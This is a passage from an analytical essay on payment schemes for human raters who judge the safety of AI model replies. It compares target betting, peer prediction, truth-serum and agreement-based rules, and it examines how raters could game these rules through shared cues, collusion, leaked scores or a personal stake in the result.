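| Follows a keyword in 50% of items | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Copies one chatbot, as accurate as a rater | 25.2% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Reads, then bets the wrong way round | 97.6% | 66.1% | 32.4% |

Withholding pay when both scores are at the maximum does almost nothing about keywords. Baillon and Xu add that it makes the independence assumption necessary again, because each bet's chance of winning now depends on both scores. That requirement seems stricter than necessary. Without the rule, either bet would have won when both scores were at the maximum, so the rule lowers both chances of winning by the same amount and the better bet remains better.

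Baillon and Xu prove that under top-flop betting, raters prefer honesty to everyone always betting top or everyone always betting flop. In this example, honesty also pays better than copying the chatbot or following the rarer keyword, because raters who all use one cue produce many ties. But following a cue that appears in about 20% to 80% of items still pays more than honesty, and a cue as simple as the length of a reply could fall in that range.

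The last row is an equilibrium in which raters read carefully but swap the meanings of the two bets. Target betting pays well for this because most items are harmless, so nearly every item gets a high score. A developer that knew harm was rare could spot the swap and reverse it. Top-flop betting pays the same with or without the swap. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove that a scheme that doesn't know the raters' prior can't guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than such relabelling. Their own scheme also asks raters to forecast each other's reports. It pays more for honesty than for any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except relabelling. But they assume that each rater has only one signal to report, so the scheme offers no guarantee against a shared keyword.

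If the raters can talk to each other, they can defeat all three rules. When the number of items is even, they can agree that anyone who reads an even-numbered item bets on it and anyone who reads an odd-numbered item bets on the next one, so everyone wins. Drawing the other item at random after the bets would cut their win rate to about 75% in target betting, and hiding the item numbers would make the scheme harder to arrange.

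Baillon and Xu suggest making the game zero-sum, though they don't specify a payment rule. One rater's winnings would then come out of the others' pay, so the raters would gain nothing if they all colluded. But honesty couldn't earn the group anything extra either. Kong and Schoenebeck note that an earlier scheme with zero-sum payments pays the same in every equilibrium. Since reading takes effort, the raters as a group would still be better off not reading. Some would also owe money unless the developer paid them a fee first.

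Kong and colleagues instead try to make honesty the equilibrium that pays raters the most. They work with a scheme that pays each rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's, and find between seven and nine equilibria. In one example, customers rate a restaurant that satisfies somewhere between 40% and 80% of them. They earn 0.52 on average if they all answer honestly, but 0.715 each if they all say they were satisfied.

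They choose the payments so that honesty earns more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on what people saw. They then fine a rater whenever all the *other* raters give the same report. Her own report can't affect the fine, so it doesn't change her best choice, but raters earn less if they all give the same answer regardless of what they saw. The developer must know the raters' common prior to set the payments, and it needs enough raters that honest ones seldom all agree. The method cannot work with two raters, but Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 are enough in an example where the more common signal has a probability of between 50% and 90%.

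The fine is hard to use when harm is rare. In the pool where 5% of items are harmful, five honest colleagues all find nothing wrong with 56% of items, so a rater would pay the fine more than half the time even if no one did anything wrong. With 29 colleagues the figure drops to 4.5%, but it would be 53% if careful raters wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless items instead of 10%. The fine also targets raters who give every item the same answer, so raters who base their answers on a keyword can escape it because their reports vary.

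### Settling the bets on an outside score

Having an outside panel supply the score removes the reward for coordinating with the other bettors. If the panel is honest, a rater who follows the keyword wins 5.5% of the time whatever her colleagues do, and one who reads wins 8.6%. Baillon and Xu think outside scores are easier to use in practice than the game.

Settling a few bets on the panel's score and the rest on the bettors' own choices, to save money, works badly in the example. When everyone else follows the keyword, a rater who reads gains 3.1 percentage points on bets settled by the panel but loses 12.75 on the others. Honest reading pays better than the keyword only if the panel settles more than 80% of bets. Until that share reaches 96%, she still earns the most by flagging keyword items in which she saw nothing wrong.

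Gao and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They compare two ways of using a limited number of trusted reports, such as a teaching assistant's grades. When there is no trusted report, one pays by a peer-based scheme and the other pays a fixed amount. Under fairly natural conditions, the fixed payment needs no more checks than any of the peer-based schemes they examined, and it usually gives a stronger guarantee, since honesty is best whatever the other raters do. Under a peer-based scheme, a rater who stops following a cue that the others follow loses her reward for agreeing with them, a loss she doesn't face with fixed pay. Gao and colleagues count only the cost of checks, because students earn marks and not cash.

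An outside score also has drawbacks. A panel of experts takes time, so raters may wait weeks for their prizes. Having an independent organisation run the panel, so that raters trust the result, adds to the expense. The panel may also be biased, and if all its members share a clinical philosophy, a rater who knows it does better by predicting their verdict than by reporting her own. Scores from the other bettors are available as soon as the bets are in, and the developer has less power to rig them, but raters have to trust each other.

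A classifier, a program trained to label text as harmful or not, is faster and cheaper than a panel. The developer can reassure raters by freezing the program before the bets and letting an auditor check it. Its weakness is that raters can predict its errors. If it flags exactly the 15% of items that contain a certain keyword, a single rater who has worked this out wins 27.75% of the time without help from her colleagues. When she finds a harmful reply without the keyword, her best bet is the random item, so the developer doesn't learn about the harm its classifier missed.

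## Where the assumptions fail for safety ratings

The proof for target betting assumes that, before reading, a rater expects the same scores for every item in the pool. Safety raters often have reason to expect different scores. For example, a developer might mix everyday conversations with ones it collected because they looked risky, and the rater can tell which kind she has from a batch label or the first line of a prompt.

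### When the rater can see where an item came from

Suppose the rater can see that her item comes from a category where 20% of items are harmful, while the random item comes from the pool where 5% are. She and the panel are as accurate as before, and a bet still wins if at least three of the five panel members flag the item. If she reads her item and sees nothing wrong, her estimate of the chance that it is harmful falls from 20% to 5.3%, which is still above the 5% for a random item. A bet on her own item therefore wins 5.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the random one. So she bets on her own item, and the developer records a flag for an item she thought was fine.

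The rater would make the same bet if she saw harm, so she has nothing to gain from reading. She can bet on every item in the category without reading any of them and win 19.5% of the time.

A mismatch in the other direction lets real harm go unreported. Suppose the rater is checking replies to requests for recipes, and only 0.5% of those replies are harmful. If one looks harmful to her, her estimate of the chance that it is harmful rises to only 3.9%, because most apparent harm in such a safe category is a false alarm. Her own item then wins 4.5% of the time and the random one wins 5.5%, so she bets on the random one, and the developer doesn't learn about the reply even if it is harmful.

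The priors don't have to match exactly. In this example, the rater bets honestly as long as the random item's chance of being harmful falls between the chances she would give her own item after a "not harmful" signal and after a "harmful" one. With random items from a pool in which 5% are harmful, that holds for any category in which between about 0.65% and 19.1% of items are harmful. For a rater who skims, catching half the harmful items and wrongly flagging a fifth of the harmless ones, the range shrinks to between 2.1% and 7.8%. Even a mismatch that leaves honest bets comfortably profitable weakens the incentive to read. If 10% of her category is harmful, reading is worth 2.0 cents per dollar of prize, compared with 5.9 cents if the random item came from the same category.

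The natural remedy is to draw the random item from the rater's own category. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (2020) suggests much the same for a related scheme, which can treat each batch of similar questions separately. But the categories have to be the ones raters notice. If "medical" covers both hay fever and overdoses, the problem returns within it. Finer categories help, but some will contain almost no harmful items. Where one item in 1,000 is harmful, the prize would have to be about $770 to pay for the 50 cents' worth of time that reading takes.

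The developer could instead hide the source. Removing a batch label is easy, but raters can usually tell the topic from the text, and they need some of the information the developer would hide. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same advice looked less safe once the judge knew who had asked for it. Hiding the fact that a conversation came from a service for teenagers might keep raters' bets honest but make their judgements worse.

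The method is also harder to apply when raters work through hundreds of items. Baillon and Xu specify that if a rater has a signal about another item, that item should be removed from the collection, so the developer should never offer her a random item that she might already have read.

### Testing for indifference

The developer can check for mismatched priors with Baillon and Xu's indifference test by offering raters both bets before they read the material. Raters should still see what they normally see before reading, such as the batch label and the topic.

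The developer can learn little from a single choice, because an indifferent rater still has to pick something and may always pick the option listed first. The developer should vary the order and pay more for one of the bets. An indifferent rater will take the extra money, but a rater whose item comes from the 20% category will keep betting on that item until the prize on the random item is about 3.5 times as large, assuming she cares only about average pay. The premium she turns down is a rough measure of the mismatch.

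Each rater has to be tested separately, because if half the raters think their own batch is riskier and half think it is safer, their choices will split evenly, just as they might if everyone were indifferent. Even a clear failure may not mean that the priors differ, since a rater might like betting on her own item.

Raters can also pass the test and then learn the category from the text. A second version of the test, in which raters see the prompt but not the model's reply, would catch some of these cases. If the prompt alone makes raters prefer one bet, the developer should match the random items on whatever in the prompt caused the preference. Neither version tests signal assortment, which depends on how the rater's judgement relates to the panel's.

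### When the rater knows more than the panel

Suppose a reply contains a coded slur, a word that looks innocent to anyone outside a particular online community. The rater recognises it but knows that the panel probably won't, in which case each member will flag the reply 10% of the time, the same rate as for a harmless one. A bet on her item then wins 0.9% of the time. A bet on a random item from the 5% pool wins 5.5% of the time, since that item might contain a kind of harm that everybody recognises. The random item is the better bet, so she reports the reply as safe because she expects the panel to miss the slur she recognised.

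With a cutoff of two flags, she does better to flag the slur only if each panel member has at least about a 20% chance of flagging it. With a cutoff of zero, where one flag is enough to win, the chance need only be about 11%. A low cutoff therefore makes it worthwhile to flag harm that fewer members would recognise, though in the 5% pool it also reduces the value of reading from 3.1 cents to 2.0. In the pool where 20% of items are harmful, the random item is harder to beat, and with a cutoff of two each member needs about a 32% chance of flagging the slur.

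Signal assortment can hold for a rater's judgements in general and still fail for the items on which her knowledge is most valuable. Technical hazards are a good example. Suppose a chemist rates replies about chemistry, 20% of which are dangerous, and for simplicity suppose she is always right. The random item comes from the same category, so the priors match. Her chances of winning depend on what the panel understands:

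| Panel members' ability | Own item, dangerous | Own item, harmless | Random chemistry item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 80% of dangerous replies and 10% of harmless ones | 94.2% | 0.9% | 19.5% |
| Flag 30% of both | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Flag 10% of dangerous replies and 40% of harmless ones | 0.9% | 31.7% | 25.6% |

In the second row, the panel can't tell the replies apart, so both bets are equally good and the chemist's choice carries no information. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same failure in peer prediction generally, where a constant report does at least as well as an honest one if the score is independent of what the rater saw. In the third row, the panel is misled, because harmless replies full of safety warnings alarm it and fluent dangerous instructions do not. The chemist earns the most by flagging the harmless replies and passing the dangerous ones. The developer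 could reverse her answers if it knew that the panel was misled, but then it would know enough to replace the panel.

All of this depends on the rater knowing the panel's weaknesses. If she assumes that everyone will recognise the slur, she flags it honestly and loses the bet. But if the developer tells her which bets won, she may learn from a few such losses to keep quiet. Reporting only monthly totals would slow this learning, but it would make it harder for raters to check that the developer is paying them correctly.

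### What a better panel can repair

Raters again have an incentive to bet honestly if the panel has the right knowledge. The first row of the table applies when the members come from the community that uses the slur, or are chemists themselves. The same panel has to judge the rater's item or the random item, whichever she bets on. If her item went to specialists who flag a lot and the random item went to a more lenient general panel, the developer would recreate the mismatch in priors.

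The harder problem is knowing which panel each item needs. A coded slur looks like an ordinary word, so the rater may be the only person who knows that the item needs a specialist. The developer could let her choose the panel, but then she would have a reason to choose whichever one flags the most, because that makes both bets more likely to win. The developer could instead let her explain the slur to the panel in a note. That would often solve the immediate problem, but Baillon and Xu's proof for outside scores requires that the rater can't influence the score, and she could also win bets by writing a persuasive note about a harmless item.

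Specialist panels can also be noisy. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, a standard psychiatric manual, in which clinicians' agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a noisy panel, as with a lenient one, honest bets still pay best, but raters earn less from reading the items. If each panel member flags harmful items 55% of the time and harmless ones 45% of the time, reading in the 5% pool is worth 0.6 cents per dollar of prize instead of 3.1.

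If only one rater can recognise a hazard, no score based on other people's unaided judgements will reward her for reporting it. The developer needs another way to collect such reports, such as paying raters a fixed fee to describe concerns on a form and having specialists follow them up. This doesn't reward careful reading, but it avoids penalising raters for knowing something unusual.

### Severity scales and degrees of suspicion

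Developers often want to know how harmful an item is, but target betting can handle only yes-or-no signals. With two signals, the rater's chances of winning after each must average to her chance before reading, so if seeing harm makes her own item the better bet, seeing no harm must make it the worse one. With three signals, if "severe" raises her chance, "mild" and "none" must lower it on average, but "mild" alone may still raise it.

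Baillon and Xu suggest a possible workaround but warn that it would need much stronger assumptions about beliefs. The developer would split the raters into one group per severity level. One group would bet on how many other people will call an item severe, another on how many will call it mild, and so on. Ideally, each group's bets would reveal whether its members saw that level.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 90% of items are harmless, 6% mildly harmful and 4% severely harmful. Raters and panel members alike judge 90% of harmless items to be harmless, 8% mildly harmful and 2% severely harmful. In the same order, the figures are 20%, 60% and 20% for mildly harmful items, and 10%, 30% and 60% for severely harmful ones. The developer settles each bet by asking one randomly chosen panel member.

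| What the rater saw in her item | Chance that the panel member says "mild" | Chance that the panel member says "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Mild harm | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| Severe harm | 29.3% | 31.8% |
| (Random item) | 12.0% | 5.4% |

In the group betting on "severe", a rater who saw mild harm bets on her own item, since 13.2% is higher than 5.4%, and so does a rater who saw severe harm. In the group betting on "mild", both again bet on their own items, and the one who saw *severe* harm is more confident of winning. The bets therefore separate harmless items from harmful ones but don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

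Because most items are harmless, any sign of harm makes every harmful label more likely. A two-stage design might avoid this problem. Raters would first bet on whether items are harmful. A different group would then bet on severity, with the rater's own item and the random comparison item both drawn from those that several people had flagged. If 10% of the flagged items are harmless and the rest are evenly split between mild and severe, a rater who sees mild harm gives her item a 32.7% chance of a "severe" verdict, against 36.2% for a random one. She now bets on the random item, while a rater who saw severe harm still bets on her own. Baillon and Xu also point to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), whose scheme handles more than two signals but needs each rater to judge at least two items.

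A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how suspicious the rater is. Whether she is certain or only uneasy, she will flag an item whenever she thinks it is more likely to be harmful than a random item from the pool. If she gives an item a 10% chance of being harmful, she will flag it in a pool where 5% of items are harmful but not in one where 20% are. Flag rates from different pools are therefore not comparable. If a developer rates two models and compares each output with a random one from the same model, the worse model is held to an easier standard. Putting both models' outputs into one pool, without telling raters which model wrote what, holds them to the same standard.

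### Leaked scores and large prizes

A rater who already knows an item's score can bet without judging the item. If she knows that the panel gave it four flags, she bets on it even if she thinks it is harmless. In safety work, she could learn the score from published labels if the item comes from a public test set, or from a colleague who has already received a prize for betting on the same item. For hotels, Baillon and Xu suggest using the bets with test guests before a new hotel opens. The equivalent for safety ratings is to use new outputs, ideally from a model that nobody outside the company has used, and to close all bets on an item before paying out any of them.

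Large prizes make it worthwhile to look for leaks. A rater who could see the panel's verdict on her own item in advance would win 10.7% of the time without reading it, compared with 8.6% for an honest reader. That knowledge would be worth about 5 cents an item with a $1 prize, but 83 cents with the $16 prize that compensates for two minutes' reading in the 5% pool.

She doesn't need a leak, either. Suppose she works out that the panel nearly always flags replies that mention a drug dose, and that this raises her chance of winning by one percentage point. Once she knows the rule, she can use it on every item. At 500 items a week, she would earn an extra $5 a week with a $1 prize and $80 with a $16 prize. Rotating the panel's members and keeping their names secret would make such rules harder to learn. Adding risky items to the pool also helps, because a prize of about $4.80 is enough when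 20% of items are harmful. The developer must then make sure raters can't tell the added items from the others.

### Raters who gain from the result

Baillon and Xu assume that raters want only the prize, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* likewise assumes that raters have no stake in the result. A safety rater may well have a stake, such as shares in the company that wants to launch the model.

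There is a general limit on what payment can do about this. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, considers experts who report the probability of a future event to a decision-maker. In its example, a city asks experts how likely a severe flood is, and the higher their average answer, the more it invests in barriers. Each expert gains or loses some amount for every dollar the city invests. Once everyone knows whether the flood happened, the city also pays the experts from a limited budget, using a proper scoring rule.

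No payment scheme can guarantee the decision the city would have made if it had known the experts' real beliefs, unless that decision ignores the experts altogether. The proof holds however the city turns the experts' reports into a decision.

The reason is easiest to see with the Brier rule, which lowers an expert's expected score by 2*d*² if she misstates her belief by *d*. Suppose she earns $100 times her score, and also gains 20 cents for each percentage point she adds to her report. Overstating her belief by *d* gains her $20 × *d* and costs her $200 × *d*² in expected pay. The gain is larger for any overstatement below 0.1, and she does best by overstating by 0.05. Doubling the payment for her score halves this exaggeration to 0.025, but no finite payment removes it.

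The guarantee is weakest when a small change in the estimate can make the decision jump. If a company launches a model whenever the estimated risk is below 1%, a tiny exaggeration can determine whether it launches. Wüthrich and colleagues show that when the decision has a jump of size *d*, it will be off by at least *d*/16 for some beliefs, however large the budget and however small the stakes.

For smoother decisions, the city can get close to what it wants. Wüthrich and colleagues design a payment rule that puts more of the money where a change in the report would move the decision most. If the investment rises in a straight line with the average report, the error satisfies

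error ≤ 6 × (γ / β) × ℓ² / n

where γ is the sum of the experts' stakes, β is the budget, ℓ is how much the investment rises as the average report goes from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of experts. In their example the city invests between $30 million and $130 million, so ℓ is $100 million. With 20 experts, a budget of $5 million and stakes adding up to one cent per dollar invested, the investment would be wrong by at most $6 million. The city can reduce the error by spending more, making the decision less responsive or asking more experts. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that if more experts share the same budget, each has less reason to work hard on the forecast.

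Bribery is easier to deal with than a stake the experts already have. A construction firm that earns 5% of whatever the city invests might offer each expert a share of the investment. But it would owe that share on the whole sum, including the $30 million the city would have spent anyway. If the budget is large enough, the bribe would cost the firm more than it brings in, so the firm doesn't offer one, and the city gets exactly the decision it wanted. In the example, a budget of $5 million is enough with 20 experts, and $1 million is enough with 100.

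Safety ratings have no later outcome on which to base these payments, and a target bet offers the rater only two options, so she can't shade her answer slightly as she could a number. This helps in one respect, because even the smallest possible lie loses her a definite amount of money on average. In the 5% pool with a $16 prize, a rater who saw harm gives up an average of $3.68 by reporting "safe", and one who saw none gives up 57 cents by flagging. A stake in the result worth less than these amounts won't change her bet. But these figures assume that she has only two possible signals. If she can have any degree of suspicion, some items will seem to her almost exactly as risky as a random one, and for those even a tiny stake can decide the bet.

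How much a rater with a stake in the result gains by hiding a flag depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Suppose she would gain $1,000 if the share of flagged items fell from 100% to zero, and proportionally less for smaller falls. If the developer averages 2,000 reports, hiding one flag is worth 50 cents to her, and she is better off reporting the harm. If a single flag can stop a launch from which she would gain $1,000, hiding it is worth the full $1,000, which is too much for the bet to offset. Recusal seems the better remedy in that case.

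Other raters may share her interest. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* analyses customers who report whether a web service was slow and receive a refund that grows with the share of complaints. Without further payments, everyone complains. The remedy is a side payment based on whether a customer's report matches another customer's, with a bigger reward for matching on a rarer answer. Honesty is an equilibrium if the side payment's scale is larger than

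R / (n × δ)

where *R* is the maximum refund, *n* is the number of customers reporting on the service, and δ measures how much a customer's own experience changes what she expects of the others. The required payment falls as *n* grows, because each report has less effect on the refund.

Universal complaining is still an equilibrium, and it pays customers more than honesty does. The paper shows that a larger side payment can eliminate this equilibrium if customers believe that at least a few others will be honest regardless of pay. This belief seems plausible in a large group of contractors, but less so in a small team whose bonuses all depend on the same launch.

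### What an honest bet reveals

When none of these problems arises, the developer learns from the bet whether the rater thinks her item is more likely than a random one to get a high score. If the score tracks harm as she understands it, the bet reflects her own judgement of the item. That judgement may still be poor. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicting suicide risk did only marginally better than chance. Suppose a rater judges 55% of harmful items and 45% of harmless ones to be harmful. In the pool where 5% of items are harmful, her honest flag raises the chance that an item is harmful only from 5% to 6%.

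The bets also can't expose a mistake that the rater and the panel share. If they all believe that ending a reply with a helpline number makes it safe, a rater who bets accordingly will tend to win, even if the reply harms the reader.

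## Other payment schemes and what each assumes

Paying raters simply for matching a peer fails because a rater who sees harm usually still expects her peer to say "safe". The schemes in this section avoid this problem by comparing the flags on her item with the number she would have expected before reading it. Target betting uses a random item for that comparison. The alternatives rely on the developer's calculations, raters' forecasts, reports about other items, a price or a trusted reviewer. Each needs its own assumptions, and some remove limits of target betting, such as the restriction to yes-or-no answers.

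### Peer prediction with a known prior

In the original peer prediction scheme, by Miller and colleagues, the rater says only what she saw and the developer makes the forecast for her. It calculates how likely a peer is to flag the item given her report, and pays her by a proper scoring rule once the peer has reported. In the running example, a flag becomes a forecast of 30.7%, and "safe" becomes a forecast of 10.8%. Under the Brier rule, at $1 a point, the payments are:

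| Rater's report | Peer flags | Peer says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | $0.04 | $0.81 |
| "Safe" | −$0.59 | $0.98 |

A rater who flags earns 17 cents less than if she had said "safe" when the peer says "safe", and 63 cents more when the peer flags. She should therefore flag if she thinks the peer has more than a 20.8% chance of flagging, which she thinks only after seeing harm. Honesty is an equilibrium because a proper scoring rule pays best on the forecast she believes, and the developer uses that forecast if she reports honestly.

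The developer can add 59 cents to every payment so that nobody owes money, and can multiply the payments to reward effort. At this scale, reading an item is worth only 1.1 cents to a rater. To cover 50 cents of a rater's time, the developer would have to multiply the payments by about 47, and the best and worst payments for an item would then differ by $73.

The scheme requires all raters to share one prior and the developer to know it. Suppose the developer thinks that 20% of the pool is harmful while the raters think 5% is. Its payments then favor a flag only if the rater thinks the peer is more than 35.2% likely to flag. A rater who sees harm still puts the chance below that, and so says "safe". Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, reply that this is circular. If the past raters were honest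 without the scheme, the developer didn't need it, and if they weren't, their ratings don't reveal the prior. A developer could avoid this circularity by having trusted reviewers label a sample, but its raters would still have to share the prior estimated from that sample.

The scheme works with any number of answers, provided that each signal leads to a different forecast. It also lets raters report degrees of suspicion. For pools with two types of item, such as harmful and harmless, Miller and colleagues prove that the developer can offer, for example, four grades covering equal ranges of the probability of harm, and that honest raters will pick the grade containing their own estimate. The proof assumes that stronger warning signs always mean a higher probability of harm.

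Because the payments vary in size, a cautious rater may misreport. Miller and colleagues' main remedy is to pay in lottery tickets, so that her score determines her chance of winning a fixed prize. This works for any scheme whose payments have an upper and a lower limit. The developer could also average her score over several peers, which reduces the risk but can't remove it, because all the peers judge the same item.

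A further assumption is that the rater knows nothing else that would help her predict the peer's rating. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks only for her opinion of its quality, she may adjust it towards theirs. They recommend asking separately how the proposal looks from each discipline. Safety raters could similarly be asked how a reply looks to a clinician and to a layperson. This wouldn't help with the coded slur from the previous section, because the rater's peers don't recognise it.

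### Asking raters for forecasts

If the developer doesn't know the prior, it can ask the raters to make the forecasts themselves. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each rater for her answer and for the share of raters she expects to give each answer. A rater who gives answer *k* scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × sum over all answers *j* of x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ is the share of raters who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of all raters' forecasts of that share, and *y* is the rater's own forecast. The positive number α sets how much accurate forecasting counts. The first term rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the raters as a group predicted. The second is highest when the rater forecasts what she really expects.

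Suppose many honest raters read a harmful item. About 80% flag it, but the geometric mean of their forecasts is only 24.9%, so a flag scores 1.17 on the first term and "safe" scores −1.29. On a harmless item, a flag scores −0.18 and "safe" scores 0.03. A rater who saw harm doesn't know whether the item is harmful, so she expects 0.22 from flagging and −0.36 from saying "safe". A rater who saw nothing wrong expects −0.17 from flagging and 0.02 from saying "safe". More generally, raters who saw harm forecast more flags than raters who didn't, so each rater expects the group to underestimate how many people agree with her.

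When α is 1, the raters' scores always add up to zero. When α is less than 1, the honest equilibrium has the highest average score of any equilibrium. The scheme also doesn't reward raters for all relying on a keyword that everyone can see. If they all flag the items that contain it, they also all predict those flags, so no answer is more common than predicted and everyone scores zero.

The main drawback is that the proof needs a large group of raters for each item, so that no single report moves the averages much. A developer that pays for two to six ratings per item can't use it. The score also has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a tiny forecast is a huge negative number. A developer paying in lottery tickets would have to set a minimum first.

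Witkowski and Parkes have a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three raters. The developer raises a second rater's forecast if the first rater flags the item, or lowers it if she says "safe", and then scores the adjusted forecast against a third rater's report. A rater who saw harm has evidence that the second rater lacked, so she expects raising the forecast to bring it closer to the truth. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that raters can earn the maximum under this version by all giving the same answer every time.

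Choice matching, proposed by Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick in 2019, pays each rater partly for her own forecast and partly for the average forecast score of the other raters who gave the same answer. In the example, honest flaggers forecast 30.7% and honest raters who say "safe" forecast 10.8%. A rater who saw harm believes the flaggers' forecast. Under the Brier rule, she expects flaggers to score 0.57 on average and those who say "safe" to score 0.49, so she expects to earn more by flagging. These expected payments are the same as in peer prediction, but the developer doesn't have to calculate any forecasts. The scheme works for any number of answers. It assumes that people who saw the same thing hold the same beliefs, and that people who saw different things hold different beliefs. Raters can instead forecast something else the developer can later verify, as long as what they saw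 in the item affects what they expect.

Witkowski and Parkes don't assume that raters share a prior. In the simpler of their two schemes, a rater forecasts the chance that a peer will see harm, both before and after she reads the item. The developer scores both forecasts by a proper scoring rule, and counts a rise as a flag and a fall as "safe". One rater might go from 13.5% to 30.7%, and another, who thinks that 20% of the pool is harmful, from 24% to 56.7%. Both raters' forecasts rose, so both have reported harm. A rater's pay depends only on how well her forecasts predict the peer's rise or fall, so she can't gain by disguising her own.

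In Witkowski and Parkes's other scheme, the rater's second report is an ordinary flag or "safe". The developer moves her first forecast up or down by a fixed step δ and scores both the original and the moved version. This gives her a reason to state a first forecast closer to one half than her real belief. With a step of 0.1, a rater who believes 13.5% would do best to state 17.2%. They calculate the best distortion and have the developer apply it for her, so she can state her real belief.

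The step must not exceed twice the gap between the rater's forecasts after the two signals. The limit is 0.40 in the 5% pool and 0.05 in a pool where only 0.5% of items are harmful. The developer therefore has to know roughly how much a signal changes the forecast of the rater whose forecast changes least.

Both schemes require the rater to make her first forecast before she learns anything from the item, which is easy if she sees the category before the conversation. Both schemes handle only yes-or-no signals, and raters who all agree to flag everything can forecast one another almost perfectly.

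### Learning the baseline from other items

Forecasts take time, and many people find them hard. A developer with a large pool can instead estimate how common each answer is from the reports. One family of schemes pays raters for matching a peer but divides the reward by the answer's share of all reports. In the running example, a matching flag would pay $7.41 (1/0.135) and a matching "safe" would pay $1.16. This supports honesty for yes-or-no answers but can fail on a severity scale. In the previous section's example, a rater who saw mild harm gives the peer a 25.8% chance of saying "mild" and a 13.2% chance of saying "severe". Since 12% of all reports are "mild" and 5.4% are "severe", she expects $2.15 from reporting "mild" and $2.44 from reporting "severe", so she exaggerates.

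Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, solve this with a square root. The reward for matching on an answer *a* is

K / √P(two raters of the same item both say *a*)

where *K* sets the scale. In the severity example, two raters both say "mild" on 3.1% of items and both say "severe" on 1.7%. With *K* at $1, the rater who saw mild harm now expects $1.47 from "mild", $1.01 from "severe" and 71 cents from "safe". Raters who saw severe harm or none also do best to say so.

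The proof takes one line. Write P(a, b) for the chance that two raters of an item see *a* and *b* respectively. If the peer is honest, a rater who saw *a* prefers to report it rather than *b* whenever

√P(a, a) × √P(b, b) ≥ P(a, b)

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds here if raters are interchangeable, meaning any two are equally likely to see each thing in a given item. Psychiatrists with conflicting clinical philosophies are not interchangeable. Kamble and colleagues suggest using preliminary questions to sort such people into groups, which might work if a few questions can identify their philosophies.

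The developer estimates the probabilities from items that the rater hasn't judged, so she can't influence the estimates. The developer needs many items in total, but each rater needs to judge only one. Raters don't have to know the probabilities or agree about them.

With a large enough pool, honesty pays about as well as any equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, assuming each rater has only one signal to report. In the yes-or-no example, honest raters average $1.08 an item, and raters who all say "safe" to everything get $1.00. But if they all use a second signal, flagging the items that contain a keyword found in 15% of them, they average $1.31.

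Risk aversion can also lead raters to answer dishonestly under this rule. A matching flag pays $4.91 and a matching "safe" pays $1.14, so a rater who saw harm expects $1.51 from flagging and 79 cents from saying "safe". But a flag pays out only 31% of the time, while "safe" pays out 69% of the time. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay, a common way to model mild risk aversion, she says "safe". Paying in lottery tickets would fix this too.

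Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the expected agreement instead of dividing by it. Two raters share one item, and each has also judged items that the other hasn't. Gao and colleagues write the payment as

1 if the two reports on the shared item match − sum over answers *a* of F₁(a) × F₂(a)

where F₁(a) and F₂(a) are the shares of each rater's other reports that say *a*. The subtracted sum is how often their reports would match if they were about unrelated items. For honest raters in the running example:

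- Two raters agree on a shared item with probability 0.0415 + 0.7715 = 0.81300 (both flag, or both say "safe").
- They agree across different items with probability 0.135² + 0.865² = 0.76645.
- The difference is 0.04655, so each expects about 0.0466 of a unit per item.

If both raters always say "safe", their reports match on every item, shared or not, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. A rater who always says "safe" while her peer is honest also averages zero, because the peer is just as likely to say "safe" about one random item as about another. Each report affects the rater's chance of a match on that item and, through her overall flag rate, the deductions on her other items. Counting both effects, flagging an item that looked harmful earns 0.17 on average, and calling it safe loses 0.17. For an item that looked fine, calling it safe earns 0.03 on average, and flagging it loses 0.03.

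A rater who skips the reading earns nothing on average, so the developer pays only for effort. With a unit of $10.74, honest raters average 50 cents an item, which just covers two minutes' reading. Under target betting, a prize that covers the same effort costs the developer about $1.39 an item. However, the cheaper scheme can leave an unlucky rater owing money, and adding a fixed fee to prevent this reduces the saving.

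Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every item has the same prior chance of being harmful and that raters who make an effort are right more often than not. They prove that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, even when raters differ in ability or change strategy from item to item. Like Kamble and colleagues, they assume that a rater's only signal comes from reading. Raters who all follow the 15% keyword earn 0.255 of a unit, more than five times the honest amount. Zhang and colleagues' chatbot adjustment, described earlier, is a version of this subtraction for one such cue.

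With more than two answers, subtracting expected agreement can reward raters for ignoring the difference between some of them. In the severity example, honest raters earn 0.080 of a unit under the formula above. If they all report every harmful item as "mild", they earn 0.099, because they no longer disagree about severity. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder and colleagues count two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. "Mild" and "severe" meet this condition, so honest raters now also earn 0.099. But a rater who saw severe harm earns the same whether she calls it severe or mild, so she has no financial reason to report the severity accurately. Under this scheme, honesty pays more than any strategy that ignores the items, though other strategies may pay as much. The developer has to know which answers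 tend to occur together, or collect enough reports to estimate this.

### Trading on the flag rate

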